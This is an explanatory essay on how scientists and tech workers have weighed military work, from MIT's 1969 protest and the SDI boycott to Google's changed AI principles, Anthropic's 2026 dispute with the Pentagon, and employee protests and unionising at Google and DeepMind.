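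In December 1968 fifty senior professors, including the heads of biology, chemistry and physics, asked their colleagues and students to stop research on 4 March 1969 and spend the day in public discussion. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Founding Document* (1968), their statement, called the misuse of scientific knowledge "a major threat to the existence of mankind". Their criticism was directed at their own government. They wrote that its actions in Vietnam had shaken their confidence in its judgement, and they opposed its plans for missile defence and for more nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

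The professors also appealed to the good that science should do. They wanted to turn research towards environmental and social problems, and hoped their students would bring "the benefits of science and technology to mankind". On the day, the organisers handed out a second statement, *Founding Document: Beyond March 4*, in which Gottfried (1969) wrote that it "goes without saying" that many of the changes science had brought were "immeasurably beneficial". Taking the benefits for granted didn't stop him from looking for harm. He spent most of the statement on the dangers, and said scientists had largely failed to assess the long-term effects of their work on society.

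The protest was milder than some students wanted. According to a book review on Bunk, a history website, most professors thought a strike was naïve and seemed aimed as much at the university as at the government. The professors persuaded MIT's administration to endorse a day of reflection, and students could strike if they wished.

MIT's president then appointed a panel to review the university's two large defence laboratories. Its report contributed to his decision to keep Lincoln Laboratory and give up the Instrumentation Laboratory, according to the American Institute of Physics. The Instrumentation Laboratory had worked on the Apollo programme and on submarine missiles. *M. I. T. Lab Head Draper Retires Following Shift in Research Policy* (The Harvard Crimson, 1969) reported that its founder, Charles Stark Draper, challenged MIT's new policy on war research and retired. The laboratory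 became an independent non-profit company on 1 July 1973 (Draper Laboratory, 1998). Although the protest had helped to change who ran the laboratory, Wiltshire's *Draper Lab Retains MIT Connection* reported that nuclear guidance systems still dominated its work years after the split.

Bridger found that less prestigious universities, such as Northeastern in Boston, took on defence research that MIT, Harvard and Stanford had become reluctant to do. Defence laboratories ended up with younger and more conservative staff, partly because people with doubts did not apply. By the mid-1970s, Wolfe writes, most defence researchers had made their ethical choices "before they picked up their employee identification badges". If so, a lack of debate inside a defence laboratory is poor evidence that its staff never considered the ethics of their work. Bridger mainly studied the papers of elite scientists,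 so Hymans (2016), in a review of *Scientists at War*, doubts that scientists at the less prestigious universities worried less about their responsibilities.

### Why scientists protested when they did

In *Disrupting Science*, the sociologist Kelly Moore (2007) examines American scientists' protests against military ties between 1945 and 1975. She describes critics who accused other scientists, the government and industry of failing to fulfil "the promise of science to improve human life". This is good evidence that a field's ideals can give its members a standard to protest by. Members of the Society for Social Responsibility in Science, a pacifist group formed in 1949, refused any professional work they considered destructive. Twenty years later a more radical group, Science for the People, disrupted scientific meetings and turned down awards to protest that science served war and the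 wealthy instead of the poor.

Scientists could have appealed to the same ideal throughout the 1950s, but few did. Moore attributes much of the change to politics. Federal security investigations had made dissent risky until the later 1950s, and the social movements of the 1960s then supplied some of the pressure and much of the moral argument. The belief that science should benefit humanity helps to explain how scientists protested, but the Vietnam War better explains the timing. Even at the height of the protests, the most active critics were a small minority of scientists.

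Scientists did not always give their main reasons in public. Bridger found that by the mid-1960s most of the scientists who objected to spraying defoliants in Vietnam objected mainly to the war itself. The older ones had influence as technical advisers, so they criticised the technology instead. George Kistiakowsky, a chemist who had advised two presidents, resigned from a secret defence advisory group over the war, but assured a colleague that he had not become a "peacenik".

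### David Parnas and the missile defence software

David Parnas gave technical reasons for refusing to work on the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), and they seem to have been his real reasons. He was a computer scientist on a panel advising the programme, a missile defence project that critics called "Star Wars". President Reagan had presented it as a good cause, asking the scientists who had created nuclear weapons to turn their talents to "the cause of mankind and world peace" and make those weapons obsolete.

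Parnas resigned on 28 June 1985 and submitted eight short essays, which he published together as *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985). He argued that nobody could ever trust the software for such a system. It would have to tell warheads from decoys, although nobody could be sure before the battle what either would look like, and it would run on a network of computers, sensors and weapons that the enemy might already have partly destroyed. Programmers normally make military software reliable by testing it in realistic conditions and correcting it in the field. As an example of correction in the field, he mentioned debugging notes on the walls of trucks that had carried computers in Vietnam. But nobody could stage a realistic nuclear attack as a test, and a real one would be over before anyone could fix a mistake.

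Other panel members thought he had given up too early on an idea still being developed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Doubting Consultant Quits ‘Star Wars’ Panel*. In December he repeated his argument to a congressional committee (Gordon, 1985, *Scientist Assails 'Star Wars' Plan*).

Parnas said he had no political motive and no objection to weapons development in general, which is credible because he had spent more than eight years working on software for military aircraft. He was more troubled by colleagues who agreed with him that the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) would fail but wanted it to continue because it might pay for good research. He asked whether it was honest to take money that the public had provided in the hope of a working defence. In *Professor Parnas Strikes Back at the Star-Warriors*, an interview two years later, Parnas (1987) recalled scientists telling him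 that SDI was "good for my laboratory". These scientists wanted the grants even though they could see that the project would fail, so a belief in their field's goodness had not blinded them.

By the time of the interview, Parnas's objections had become political as well. He had not lost his military contracts, as he had expected to, but he no longer wanted any from the United States because he did not think its armed forces made the world more secure. He would never work on nuclear weapons, but he did not rule out other weapons, and approved of precise ones that would spare civilians. He said the claims made for SDI were so ridiculous that they had opened the eyes of "even the voluntarily blind like myself". This suggests that he had avoided thinking about some aspects of defence work for years, and that a technical problem made him start. This is only one man's recollection, but it shows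 how a narrow objection can lead to a broader one.

### The pledge to refuse Star Wars money

In the summer of 1985 academics began circulating a pledge to refuse funds from the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), mainly at Cornell and the University of Illinois. The pledge, partly reproduced by the American Physical Society, called the programme "ill conceived and dangerous" and of "dubious scientific validity". The signatories also worried that taking the money would make SDI look respectable and help it win support in Congress. The Cornell physicist David Mermin told Physics Today that every application for funds would imply a scientific endorsement, whatever disclaimers the applicant added.

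By May 1986, 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed a pledge to refuse funding from the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), including majorities in 59 physics departments, according to Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize*. Bridger reports that only 15% of the signatories cited moral opposition to weapons research, while two in five signed mainly because they thought SDI was a bad technical project. Wolfe infers that the second group would have had no problem with more plausible weapons.

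A poll of physicists supports her inference. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which campaigned against SDI, hired a polling firm to interview 549 randomly selected members of the American Physical Society. They considered SDI a step in the wrong direction by 54% to 29%, yet more of them approved than disapproved of the Trident submarine, the cruise missile and the Stealth bomber. Their opinion of SDI also depended heavily on the stage of the work.

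| Stage of SDI | In favour | Opposed |
|---|---|---|
| Basic laboratory research | 77% | 21% |
| Testing | 43% | 49% |
| Deployment | 23% | 62% |

Many of these physicists must have favoured research on a system they did not want anyone to build. They may have thought research was a cheap way to find out whether missile defence could work, or that it would produce useful science even if the defence failed. Some may have felt that basic research was harmless.

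Supporters of SDI made a moral case too. A group of about 90 scientists told a Senate subcommittee that developing a defence against nuclear attack made "good moral sense". The group's acting chairman was Frederick Seitz, the physicist who had been alarmed by Soviet research at the 1955 Geneva conference. Jack Ruina opposed the boycott on other grounds. In *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom*, he wrote that he was deeply concerned about SDI's goals, but urged extreme caution about pressuring colleagues to refuse the money.

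Researchers could also fear losing their other grants. Donald Hicks, a senior Pentagon official, told a Senate committee in July 1985 that he had little interest in funding anyone "outspoken in his rejection of department aims, even for basic research". Parnas's experience suggests that the Pentagon did not always act on this view, but a young physicist without his reputation might not have wanted to take the risk.

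The boycott did not stop SDI. Hymans notes that scientists' influence on defence policy had declined as their opposition grew, and that the government committed enormous sums to the programme anyway. Bridger explains that the Pentagon no longer depended on elite universities, because other universities and private firms had learned to do the work. Hymans thinks professors had also lost power to administrators within their own universities, and that Reagan's supporters backed SDI as a matter of faith, so technical criticism could not change their minds. On either account, physicists who signed the pledge kept themselves out of the project but did little to hinder the Pentagon.

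### Deterrence as a good cause

People who build weapons can also believe that their work does good. Deterrence is the idea that a country prevents attacks by being able to retaliate, so a weapons designer can see her work as keeping the peace. In *An Ethical Evolution* (2015), a review of Bridger's book in American Scientist, the historian Jacob Hamblin describes deterrence as the ethical justification that American scientists had relied on for decades. Herbert York, who directed research at the Pentagon from 1958 to 1961, called his memoir *Making Weapons, Talking Peace*. Scientists of his generation often believed that they could do the most good by staying inside the government and arguing for restraint.

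In the 1980s the anthropologist Hugh Gusterson did fieldwork among scientists at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, which designs nuclear weapons. In *Nuclear Rites* (1996), he reports that many of them had thought about the ethics of their work and saw deterrence as the moral course, believing that they were building weapons so that nobody would use them. His fieldwork suggests that working alongside others who shared this view made it easier to maintain.

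Justifying weapons work as deterrence differs from most descriptions of a field as beneficial, because believing in deterrence requires keeping in mind what the weapons do. It may still draw attention away from ways deterrence could fail, such as a false alarm or a leader who decides to strike first. A government can also use weapons for purposes that the scientists who made them didn't intend. Hamblin points out that the scientists who made the first atomic bombs typically said they had done it to deter Hitler, but the United States used the bombs on Japan.

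Belief in deterrence also gave some weapons scientists a reason to object to the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). Bridger argues that SDI alarmed both the older generation and the critics of the Vietnam War because it threatened deterrence. If people thought a country could survive a nuclear war, leaders might be more willing to risk one. Other defence scientists disagreed, including Edward Teller, a leading designer of the hydrogen bomb, who promoted SDI. Both sides claimed to be preventing war, so their good intentions can't explain why they took different positions.

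### What AI researchers have told pollsters

AI researchers also distinguish between kinds of defence work. A 2020 report by CSET, the Georgetown research centre, surveyed 160 AI professionals in American industry and found that most were positive or neutral about working on Pentagon-funded projects. For *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences. The respondents overwhelmingly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person's decision, but were much less opposed to work on military logistics. They had little trust in national armed forces to shape AI in the public interest, and far more in scientific and international organisations.

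These results are compatible, because the surveys asked different people about different things. An engineer could be happy to improve the Pentagon's supply chains and still refuse to work on a weapon that chooses its own targets. Both samples were small, and people with strong opinions may have been more likely to reply.

Neither survey is a good guide to current opinion. Zhang and colleagues collected their answers in 2019, a year after Google employees protested against a Pentagon contract and well before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Since then, the invasion may have persuaded some researchers that democracies need better weapons, while the use of AI to choose targets in Gaza may have turned others against military work.

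### When military funding pays for "basic research"

Some researchers who accept military money do not think of themselves as doing defence work. Academics often consider basic research, which seeks general knowledge with no particular use in mind, morally different from developing a weapon. Hamblin traces this habit to the years after the Second World War, when Vannevar Bush's report *Science: The Endless Frontier* encouraged scientists to emphasise basic research so that they could accept military funds without calling the work military.

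Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024), in *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, argue that the label "basic research" still lets academics keep military purposes out of view. They gathered 7,187 documents in which American defence agencies invited applications for research funding between 2007 and 2023. They searched the collection by computer and read some calls closely, including those from three programmes that the Pentagon classifies as basic research.

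In the 2024 call for the Vannevar Bush Faculty Fellowship, officials asked for "ambitious 'blue sky' research" and quoted a definition of basic research as study "without specific applications" in mind, but they also required the work to be "related to long-term national security needs". Under neuroscience, they suggested brain-machine interfaces "to facilitate the integration of the warfighters and future AI agents". In 2016, officials in the same programme had wanted such interfaces to help people recover from brain injuries. In another call, the Army Research Office invited historically Black colleges to study lidar, which measures distance with laser light, and mentioned that it could support "field artillery targeting".

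Widder and colleagues conclude that applicants learn to think about problems as the Pentagon does, since this improves their chances of winning a grant. Calling the research "basic" then gives them "moral wiggle room", because they can tell themselves that someone else will decide how to use the results. At Carnegie Mellon University, which gets 42% of its research funding from the Defense Department, non-weapons research included an autonomous tactical vehicle named Crusher, to which the university had not fitted any weapons.

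A defender of such funding can reply that basic research can serve many different purposes. Doctors may use a discovery about the brain to help paralysed patients, and ecologists use lidar to map forests. Researchers also know how to write for a funder, so an applicant might add a sentence about soldiers and then do the work she had already planned. The Pentagon may still benefit from her research without having changed it.

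The wording of the calls also makes it less likely that academics fail to notice the military purpose, since anyone who applied for the Bush fellowship had to read about warfighters. People seem more likely to use the label to excuse a purpose they have noticed than to be misled by it. Sireesh Gururaja, who co-wrote the paper, acknowledges that military funding partly supports his work, though not the paper itself, so at least one recipient has thought hard about the issue.

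Widder and colleagues studied funding calls, which don't show what researchers were thinking, and they say they are less interested in attributing intentions than in tracing how military problems become research topics. They also did not examine which projects received funding. A follow-up study could ask grant-holders to list possible uses of their work and compare their answers with the uses named in the call. If most left out the artillery and the warfighters, while colleagues with civilian grants for similar work readily named military uses, the label would probably be affecting what they notice. If the grant-holders listed the military uses and defended them, they would be more like the weapons designers at Livermore.

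## Do company mottos and principles hold when a defence contract is at stake?

Mottos and principles have held poorly when a company could rewrite them alone. Google removed its pledge not to build AI for weapons less than seven years after making it, and in 2026 it agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models for any lawful purpose. That year Anthropic refused to drop two restrictions from its military terms, and the government tried to exclude it from all defence business.

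### "Don't be evil" as a promise

Google's founders told investors in 2004 that the company would not be evil, and used search and advertising as their examples. In the passage reproduced in *Google on Not Being Evil*, they wrote that search results were unbiased and that Google took no payment for them. They did not mention armies or police forces, which were not yet obvious customers for a search engine.

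Google also put the motto in its code of conduct, which explained that "don't be evil" meant giving users unbiased access to information and "doing the right thing more generally", including obeying the law and treating colleagues with respect. Google cut this explanation in May 2018 and moved the motto to the last sentence of the code, according to ABA Journal's *Google violated its 'don't be evil' code*. That sentence urges staff to speak up if they see something they think isn't right, but the edit left them with less guidance on what to object to. Google was in a dispute with its staff at the time over Project Maven, a Pentagon project that used AI to analyse drone footage, but there is no evidence that the dispute prompted the edit.

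In November 2021, three software engineers sued Google, arguing that the motto was legally binding. Google had fired Paul Duke, Sophie Waldman and Rebecca Rivers after they protested against its dealings with US Customs and Border Protection. Connecticut Public's *Ex-Google workers sue company, saying it betrayed 'Don't Be Evil' motto* (2021) reports that they had signed conduct rules containing the motto when they joined. They argued that these rules made protesting part of their job, and that Google had therefore broken its contract by punishing them for it. Google said it had fired them for accessing information outside the scope of their work.

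A court would have had to decide what "evil" means. The engineers' lawyer, Laurie Burgess, argued that juries interpret all sorts of contract terms and that this one was not too strange to enforce. But Duke and Waldman joined Google before it cut its explanation of the motto, and Rivers joined afterwards, so a jury might have found that the company had promised them different things.

No court ruled on the argument. Dave and Love reported for Reuters that the workers settled a related labour case with Google in March 2022 on undisclosed terms, and that the suit over the motto ended too. Google had argued in the labour case that employees had no right to dictate whom it did business with.

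### What the 2018 principles excluded

Google made a more precise promise on 7 June 2018, after months of internal debate over Maven that Kelleher (2018) describes in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*. In *AI at Google: our principles*, Google set out seven objectives, such as being socially beneficial, and four kinds of AI that it would not design or deploy:

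- technologies likely to cause overall harm
- weapons, and other technologies whose main purpose is to injure people or directly help others to do so
- surveillance technologies that violate "internationally accepted norms"
- technologies meant for ends that conflict with broadly recognised principles of human rights and international law

Google called its principles "concrete standards" that would affect its business decisions. Peter Asaro, an academic who had co-written a letter urging the company to stop developing military technology, called the weapons pledge "really strong", according to Stanford CIS's *Google just released a set of ethical principles*. He was less impressed by the surveillance pledge, because norms differ around the world and Google had not said whose it would follow. The pledge on overall harm was weaker still, because it let Google proceed with a risky technology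 if the company judged that the benefits substantially outweighed the risks.

Google's principles allowed some defence work, though some employees took them as a promise to stay out of war. In the same document, Google said it would keep working with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity, training, recruitment and search and rescue. In December 2022, with the pledge still in force, it won a share of a $9 billion Pentagon cloud-computing contract. The principles might even have allowed Maven, since software that analyses drone footage is not itself a weapon, and Google could have denied that the software directly helped anyone to cause injury.

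### What Google changed in 2025

In February 2025 Google removed its exclusion of weapons and surveillance, citing "a global competition taking place for AI leadership", according to The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal*. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, another senior executive, announced the change and argued that democracies should lead AI development. They also argued that companies and governments with shared values should work together to support national security.

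| Text | Weapons | Surveillance |
|---|---|---|
| Principles of 2018 | Google will not design or deploy AI for weapons | Google will not design or deploy AI for surveillance that violates international norms |
| Principles since February 2025 | No specific exclusion | No specific exclusion |
| Gemini agreement of April 2026 | The system "should not be used for" autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight | The system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance |

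The revised principles still commit Google to human oversight and to widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. But they no longer list any uses that Google will refuse, so an employee who objects to a weapons project now has to argue that it breaks international law or does more harm than good.

Competition alone does not explain the timing. In 2017, a year before Google made the pledge, China had already announced its plan to lead the world in AI. Google had also left itself room to change the pledge, saying in 2018 that it was willing to adapt its approach as it learned.

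### The Gemini agreement

In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". The Pentagon gets Google's general-purpose models rather than custom-built military software, and it can ask Google to adjust the models' safety settings and filters. Google signed a day after more than 580 of its employees urged it to refuse.

The agreement adds that Gemini "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons that lack "appropriate human oversight and control". This covers less than the 2018 pledge did, because it does not mention surveillance of people outside the United States or weapons that a person controls. The oversight condition could also apply to surveillance, in which case the Pentagon could carry out domestic mass surveillance as long as somebody supervised it.

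Legal experts doubt that even these limits bind the Pentagon. Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, reports their view that the wording "should not be used for" creates no enforceable obligation. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at LawAI, reads the contract as requiring Google to remove any technical safeguard that stops the government from doing something lawful. The agreement also doesn't define "appropriate" oversight. Google cannot see how people use Gemini on a classified network, so it probably would not learn of a breach.

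Obeying the law would not rule out mass surveillance either. According to the experts Nolan consulted, American agencies may buy personal data from commercial brokers and use AI to combine it into a detailed picture of someone's life.

Google did withdraw from one military project that year. On 11 February it left a $100 million Pentagon contest, in which it had already advanced, to build technology for commanders to direct swarms of autonomous drones by voice. The Next Web reports that Google officially cited a lack of resources, but records seen by Bloomberg showed that the decision followed an internal ethics review. If the review was the real reason, Google's staff could still stop a weapons project a year after the company deleted its pledge. But Google did not give that reason publicly, so it made no commitment that anyone could hold it to in future.

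Under Google's 2018 principles, reviewers were to consider whether the company was providing general tools or custom solutions. Selling general-purpose models while refusing to build a drone controller is consistent with those principles, but a customer on a classified network can use a general tool for a very specific purpose.

### The two uses Anthropic refused

Anthropic was already a defence contractor when its dispute with the Pentagon began. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and the company's terms allowed them to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept an "any lawful purpose" clause. The company agreed to drop most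 of its remaining restrictions, but not those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, he argued that AI made things possible that "existing law was not written to address". Better models could solve the reliability problem, but the gap in the law would remain, so a promise to act lawfully did not satisfy him. Anthropic also used its benevolent framing as a reason to refuse a customer, saying that giving up the restrictions would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded".

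On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it did not, he would either designate it a supply chain risk, a label for suppliers that might compromise military systems, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. He was threatening to treat the same company as either a danger to national security or essential to it.

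Anthropic refused, saying it could not "in good conscience" agree. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a risk under two laws.

The Pentagon's under secretary for research, Emil Michael, gave practical reasons for distrusting Anthropic. He said the company had proposed that officials call it in real time if they needed an exception to one of its restrictions. A commander could reasonably object to having to call a supplier for permission during a crisis. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation, although Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

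### How the courts have ruled

Two federal courts have reached opposite results, partly because they ruled under laws that define a supply chain risk differently. On 27 August 2026 Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco set aside the designation made under a law about the risk that "an adversary" might sabotage a military system. She also found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it. She noted that on 4 March, a day after the formal designation, Michael had written to Amodei about the draft contract, "I think we are very close here."

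Lin also found that Anthropic could not technically enforce its restrictions or see how the Pentagon used Claude. Its limits were therefore as hard to monitor as Google's, but they were outright prohibitions in its terms of use, and the Pentagon still would not accept them.

On 25 September the appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit, upheld the other designation by two votes to one under a broader procurement law from 2018. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that the majority read the law as covering anyone who manipulates a product to deny its function, whatever the motive. Judge Gregory Katsas accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions", but wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". He also held that the Pentagon had excluded the company for rejecting a contract term, not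 for its views on AI regulation.

In dissent, Judge Karen Henderson argued that the law was about deception and did not apply to a contractor that was open about its restrictions. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's terms or risk the same label. If she is right, the ruling makes it harder for every supplier to keep such a promise.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the Pentagon "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably grant it.

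### OpenAI's changing rules

Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy prohibited military uses of its models. The company then removed that prohibition but kept a ban on using its services to develop weapons or harm people. It explained the change by saying that some national security work, such as improving cybersecurity, fitted its mission.

After Anthropic's talks with the Pentagon collapsed in 2026, OpenAI accepted an "any lawful purpose" clause, even though it had publicly supported Anthropic's two restrictions. Nolan reports that customers boycotted ChatGPT and at least one senior employee resigned. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised for a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal and said the company would renegotiate parts of it. Bullock thinks OpenAI's contract, unlike Google's, seems to give some guarantee against certain kinds of domestic mass surveillance. But OpenAI has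 published only part of the contract, and he cautions that other clauses may weaken that guarantee.

### The case for letting governments decide

Supporters of these contracts think companies can sign them without betraying their ideals. They argue that rival states will use AI in their armed forces whatever American companies do, so a company that wants to protect free societies should give democracies the best tools it has. A similar argument, based on deterrence, has persuaded many weapons scientists that their work does good.

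They also argue that elected governments, not companies, should decide how to use the tools. Hegseth wrote that the president and the American people would determine the future of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials, makes the case more carefully in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026). He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier that sells the armed forces something they come to depend on and then keeps control over its lawful uses. Katsas had a similar concern about models "shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

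This view has considerable merit. Voters cannot remove Amodei, and his restrictions apply only to Claude, whereas a law passed by Congress could bind every supplier. Amodei himself wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he offered to help it move to another supplier.

But the argument mainly supports the government's right to buy from someone else, which Lin said nobody disputed. It gives much less support to barring military contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic. An "any lawful purpose" clause also leaves many decisions to whoever runs the Pentagon, because Congress has not passed laws on much of what AI makes possible. Someone who wants elected representatives to decide could therefore support Anthropic's restrictions until Congress acts.

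### What makes a promise costly to drop

Google could drop its 2018 pledge by editing a web page, without the agreement of any customer, employee or court. It did this more than a year before signing the Gemini agreement, so by then critics could accuse it of abandoning its old values, but not of breaking a current promise. OpenAI, which had only recently endorsed Anthropic's restrictions, faced a backlash almost immediately. The timing probably helped Google, although people may also have grown used to such deals by the time it signed.

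Specific promises are harder to abandon quietly than mottos. Executives can argue about whether a contract is evil, but anyone can see whether a company has removed a ban on mass surveillance from its terms. Amodei had also defended both of Anthropic's restrictions in public, so he could not have dropped them without an embarrassing explanation.

A promise is normally safer in a contract than on a web page, because one side cannot change a contract alone. This did not help Anthropic, because its customer wanted the restrictions removed. A company would find it harder to drop a promise made to someone who wants it kept, such as an employee or a civilian customer, especially if that person could sue. The three engineers tried to show that Google had made them such a promise with "Don't be evil", but they settled before a court could decide.

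The size of the business at stake matters too. The Maven contract was worth a few million dollars, so Google's pledge cost it little at first. The Pentagon has requested $54.6 billion for its autonomous warfare group alone for 2027. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, but its refusal did not deter every investor. Google, which had accepted the clause that Anthropic rejected, was investing up to $40 billion in Anthropic.

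## What have employee protests at Google achieved?

Google's employees persuaded the company to give up a Pentagon contract in 2018, but they have not ended another military contract since. Their clearest success in 2026 was over their own freedom to criticise the company. Google had its motto, "Don't be evil", throughout, so the motto alone can't explain why one protest succeeded and others failed, though it may explain why staff expected executives to listen.

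### Project Maven

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because its drones recorded far more video than analysts could watch. Google supplied machine-learning software that flagged objects in the footage, such as vehicles, for a person to check. The company said this would save lives and spare analysts tedious work. Employees who objected pointed out that the same software could help the military decide whom to strike.

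About 4,000 employees signed a petition against the contract and several resigned, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. The petitioners wrote that Google should not be in the business of war. They answered the argument that Microsoft and Amazon did similar work by saying that Google was different, partly because of its motto. On 1 June 2018 Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it expired the following year. Google published its AI principles six days later.

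The protesters quoted "Don't be evil", and executives responded with a list of things Google would not build. This is good evidence that a benevolent motto can give staff a standard to hold the company to. But Google also had little money at stake and many engineers it did not want to lose, so a petition that never mentioned the motto might have worked too.

Palantir, a data-analysis company that had long served American intelligence agencies, took over much of the project, and the Pentagon expanded it. The protest succeeded for an engineer who signed to keep her own code out of the war, but not for one who signed to keep AI out of drone surveillance.

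The protest also affected Google's reputation as a supplier. In March 2026 the New York Times reported that some Pentagon officials were still reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped a contract in 2018 (quoted in Turner, 2026, *Why I left Google DeepMind*). That reputation gives Google a reason to prove that its staff can't stop a deal, which may have made later protests harder to win.

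### A search engine for China and a cloud for Israel

In August 2018, journalists revealed that Google was developing a censored search engine for China, code-named Dragonfly. About 1,400 employees signed a letter complaining that they lacked the information to make ethical decisions about their work. A Google executive told a Senate committee in July 2019 that the company had ended the project. American politicians of both parties had also criticized the project, and Google's privacy staff had objected to it, so it is hard to say how much the letter contributed to that decision.

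Protests against Project Nimbus, by contrast, led to dismissals. Breese (2026), in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*, describes the project as a $1.2 billion deal, signed in 2021, under which Google and Amazon provide cloud computing to Israeli public bodies. In April 2024 employees occupied Google offices in New York and California. Google dismissed about 50 people, by the organisers' count, saying they had disrupted work. The organisers said some had only been standing nearby.

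Tactics probably account for part of the difference, since the Maven petitioners signed a letter while the Nimbus protesters occupied an executive's office. But Google had already become less tolerant by 2019, when it fired the three engineers who later sued over the motto.

Google also had less freedom to leave Nimbus. It could let the Maven contract expire, but the Nimbus contract barred Google and Amazon from shutting down their services in Israel or denying them to particular government bodies. Staff who objected to Nimbus were therefore asking Google to break a contract. Google says the work is not aimed at sensitive military uses, but training materials leaked in 2022 indicated that the Israeli defence ministry could use Google's tools for face detection and object tracking.

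### The letter of April 2026

In January 2026, Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, began campaigning for Google to stop serving the Department of Homeland Security, whose officers had just shot two people dead. He then tried to prevent an agreement between Google and the Pentagon. Turner thought executives would ignore a petition and could replace 100 departing engineers, but would listen to a few people they could not replace.

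Turner concentrated on Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist, who had pledged in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons. About 250 colleagues signed a private petition asking Dean to act. In March, Dean, Turner and other Google staff signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon. A former official told the New York Times that the brief had added to the government's doubts about Google. Turner also wrote a 25-page proposal for limits on military contracts and sent it to Demis Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive. Hassabis referred him to two senior policy staff, who never gave him an assessment of it.

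On 27 April more than 600 employees urged Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse classified military work. According to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026), they included more than 20 directors, senior directors and vice presidents. The organisers thought Google's proposed limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons were unenforceable, partly because Pentagon policy bars outsiders from imposing controls on its AI systems. They therefore asked Google to reject all classified work for now.

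News of the signed agreement came within a day. Turner learned of it through a chat group at 11:45 at night, and says that Google never announced it internally. A week later the letter had about 1,000 signatures, a quarter as many as the protest against Maven had gathered, although Google's workforce had roughly doubled since 2018.

Laura Nolan, who had resigned over Maven, told the reporter Beatrice Nolan that layoffs had weakened employees' bargaining power. She also said that Google had responded to Maven by closing many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made organising harder. But organisers could evidently still reach thousands of people in July 2026, when more than 4,500 Google workers signed a petition for protection against layoffs, as TechSpot's *Over 4,500 Google workers demand layoff protections* reported.

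Employees have a stronger reason to sign a petition about a threat to their own jobs than one about a contract they may never work on. A DeepMind researcher also told Beatrice Nolan that some colleagues had not heard of the Pentagon letter or even of the deal. Timing mattered too. The Maven petitioners had months to collect names before Google decided whether to renew the contract, but in 2026 Google signed the deal almost as soon as it received the letter.

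### The union drive in London

DeepMind staff in London then sought more permanent influence. *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that 98% of the Communication Workers Union's members at DeepMind backed a bid for recognition. Because only union members voted, the result does not show what most of the roughly 1,000 eligible staff thought, and Google pointed out that there had been no general vote.

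The members wanted the American and Israeli militaries to stop using Google's AI. They also asked Google to restore its 2018 pledge on weapons and surveillance, set up an independent ethics body, and let individuals refuse projects on moral grounds. One researcher told Beatrice Nolan that employees had never had much direct power, but had succeeded in the past by making controversial projects too damaging for Google to continue.

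On 20 May DeepMind refused to recognise the Communication Workers Union and Unite voluntarily, but offered to meet both unions through ACAS, Britain's public conciliation service, according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). The talks produced no agreement, and on 12 November the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, which rules on disputes over recognition. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026) reports that a union official said management had treated the talks as "an administrative box-ticking exercise", while Google said it had acted in good faith.

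The unions have asked the committee to confirm that they have enough support for a ballot. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026), an article sympathetic to the organisers, described a vote as coming soon on 1 December and put the number of staff involved at 1,200.

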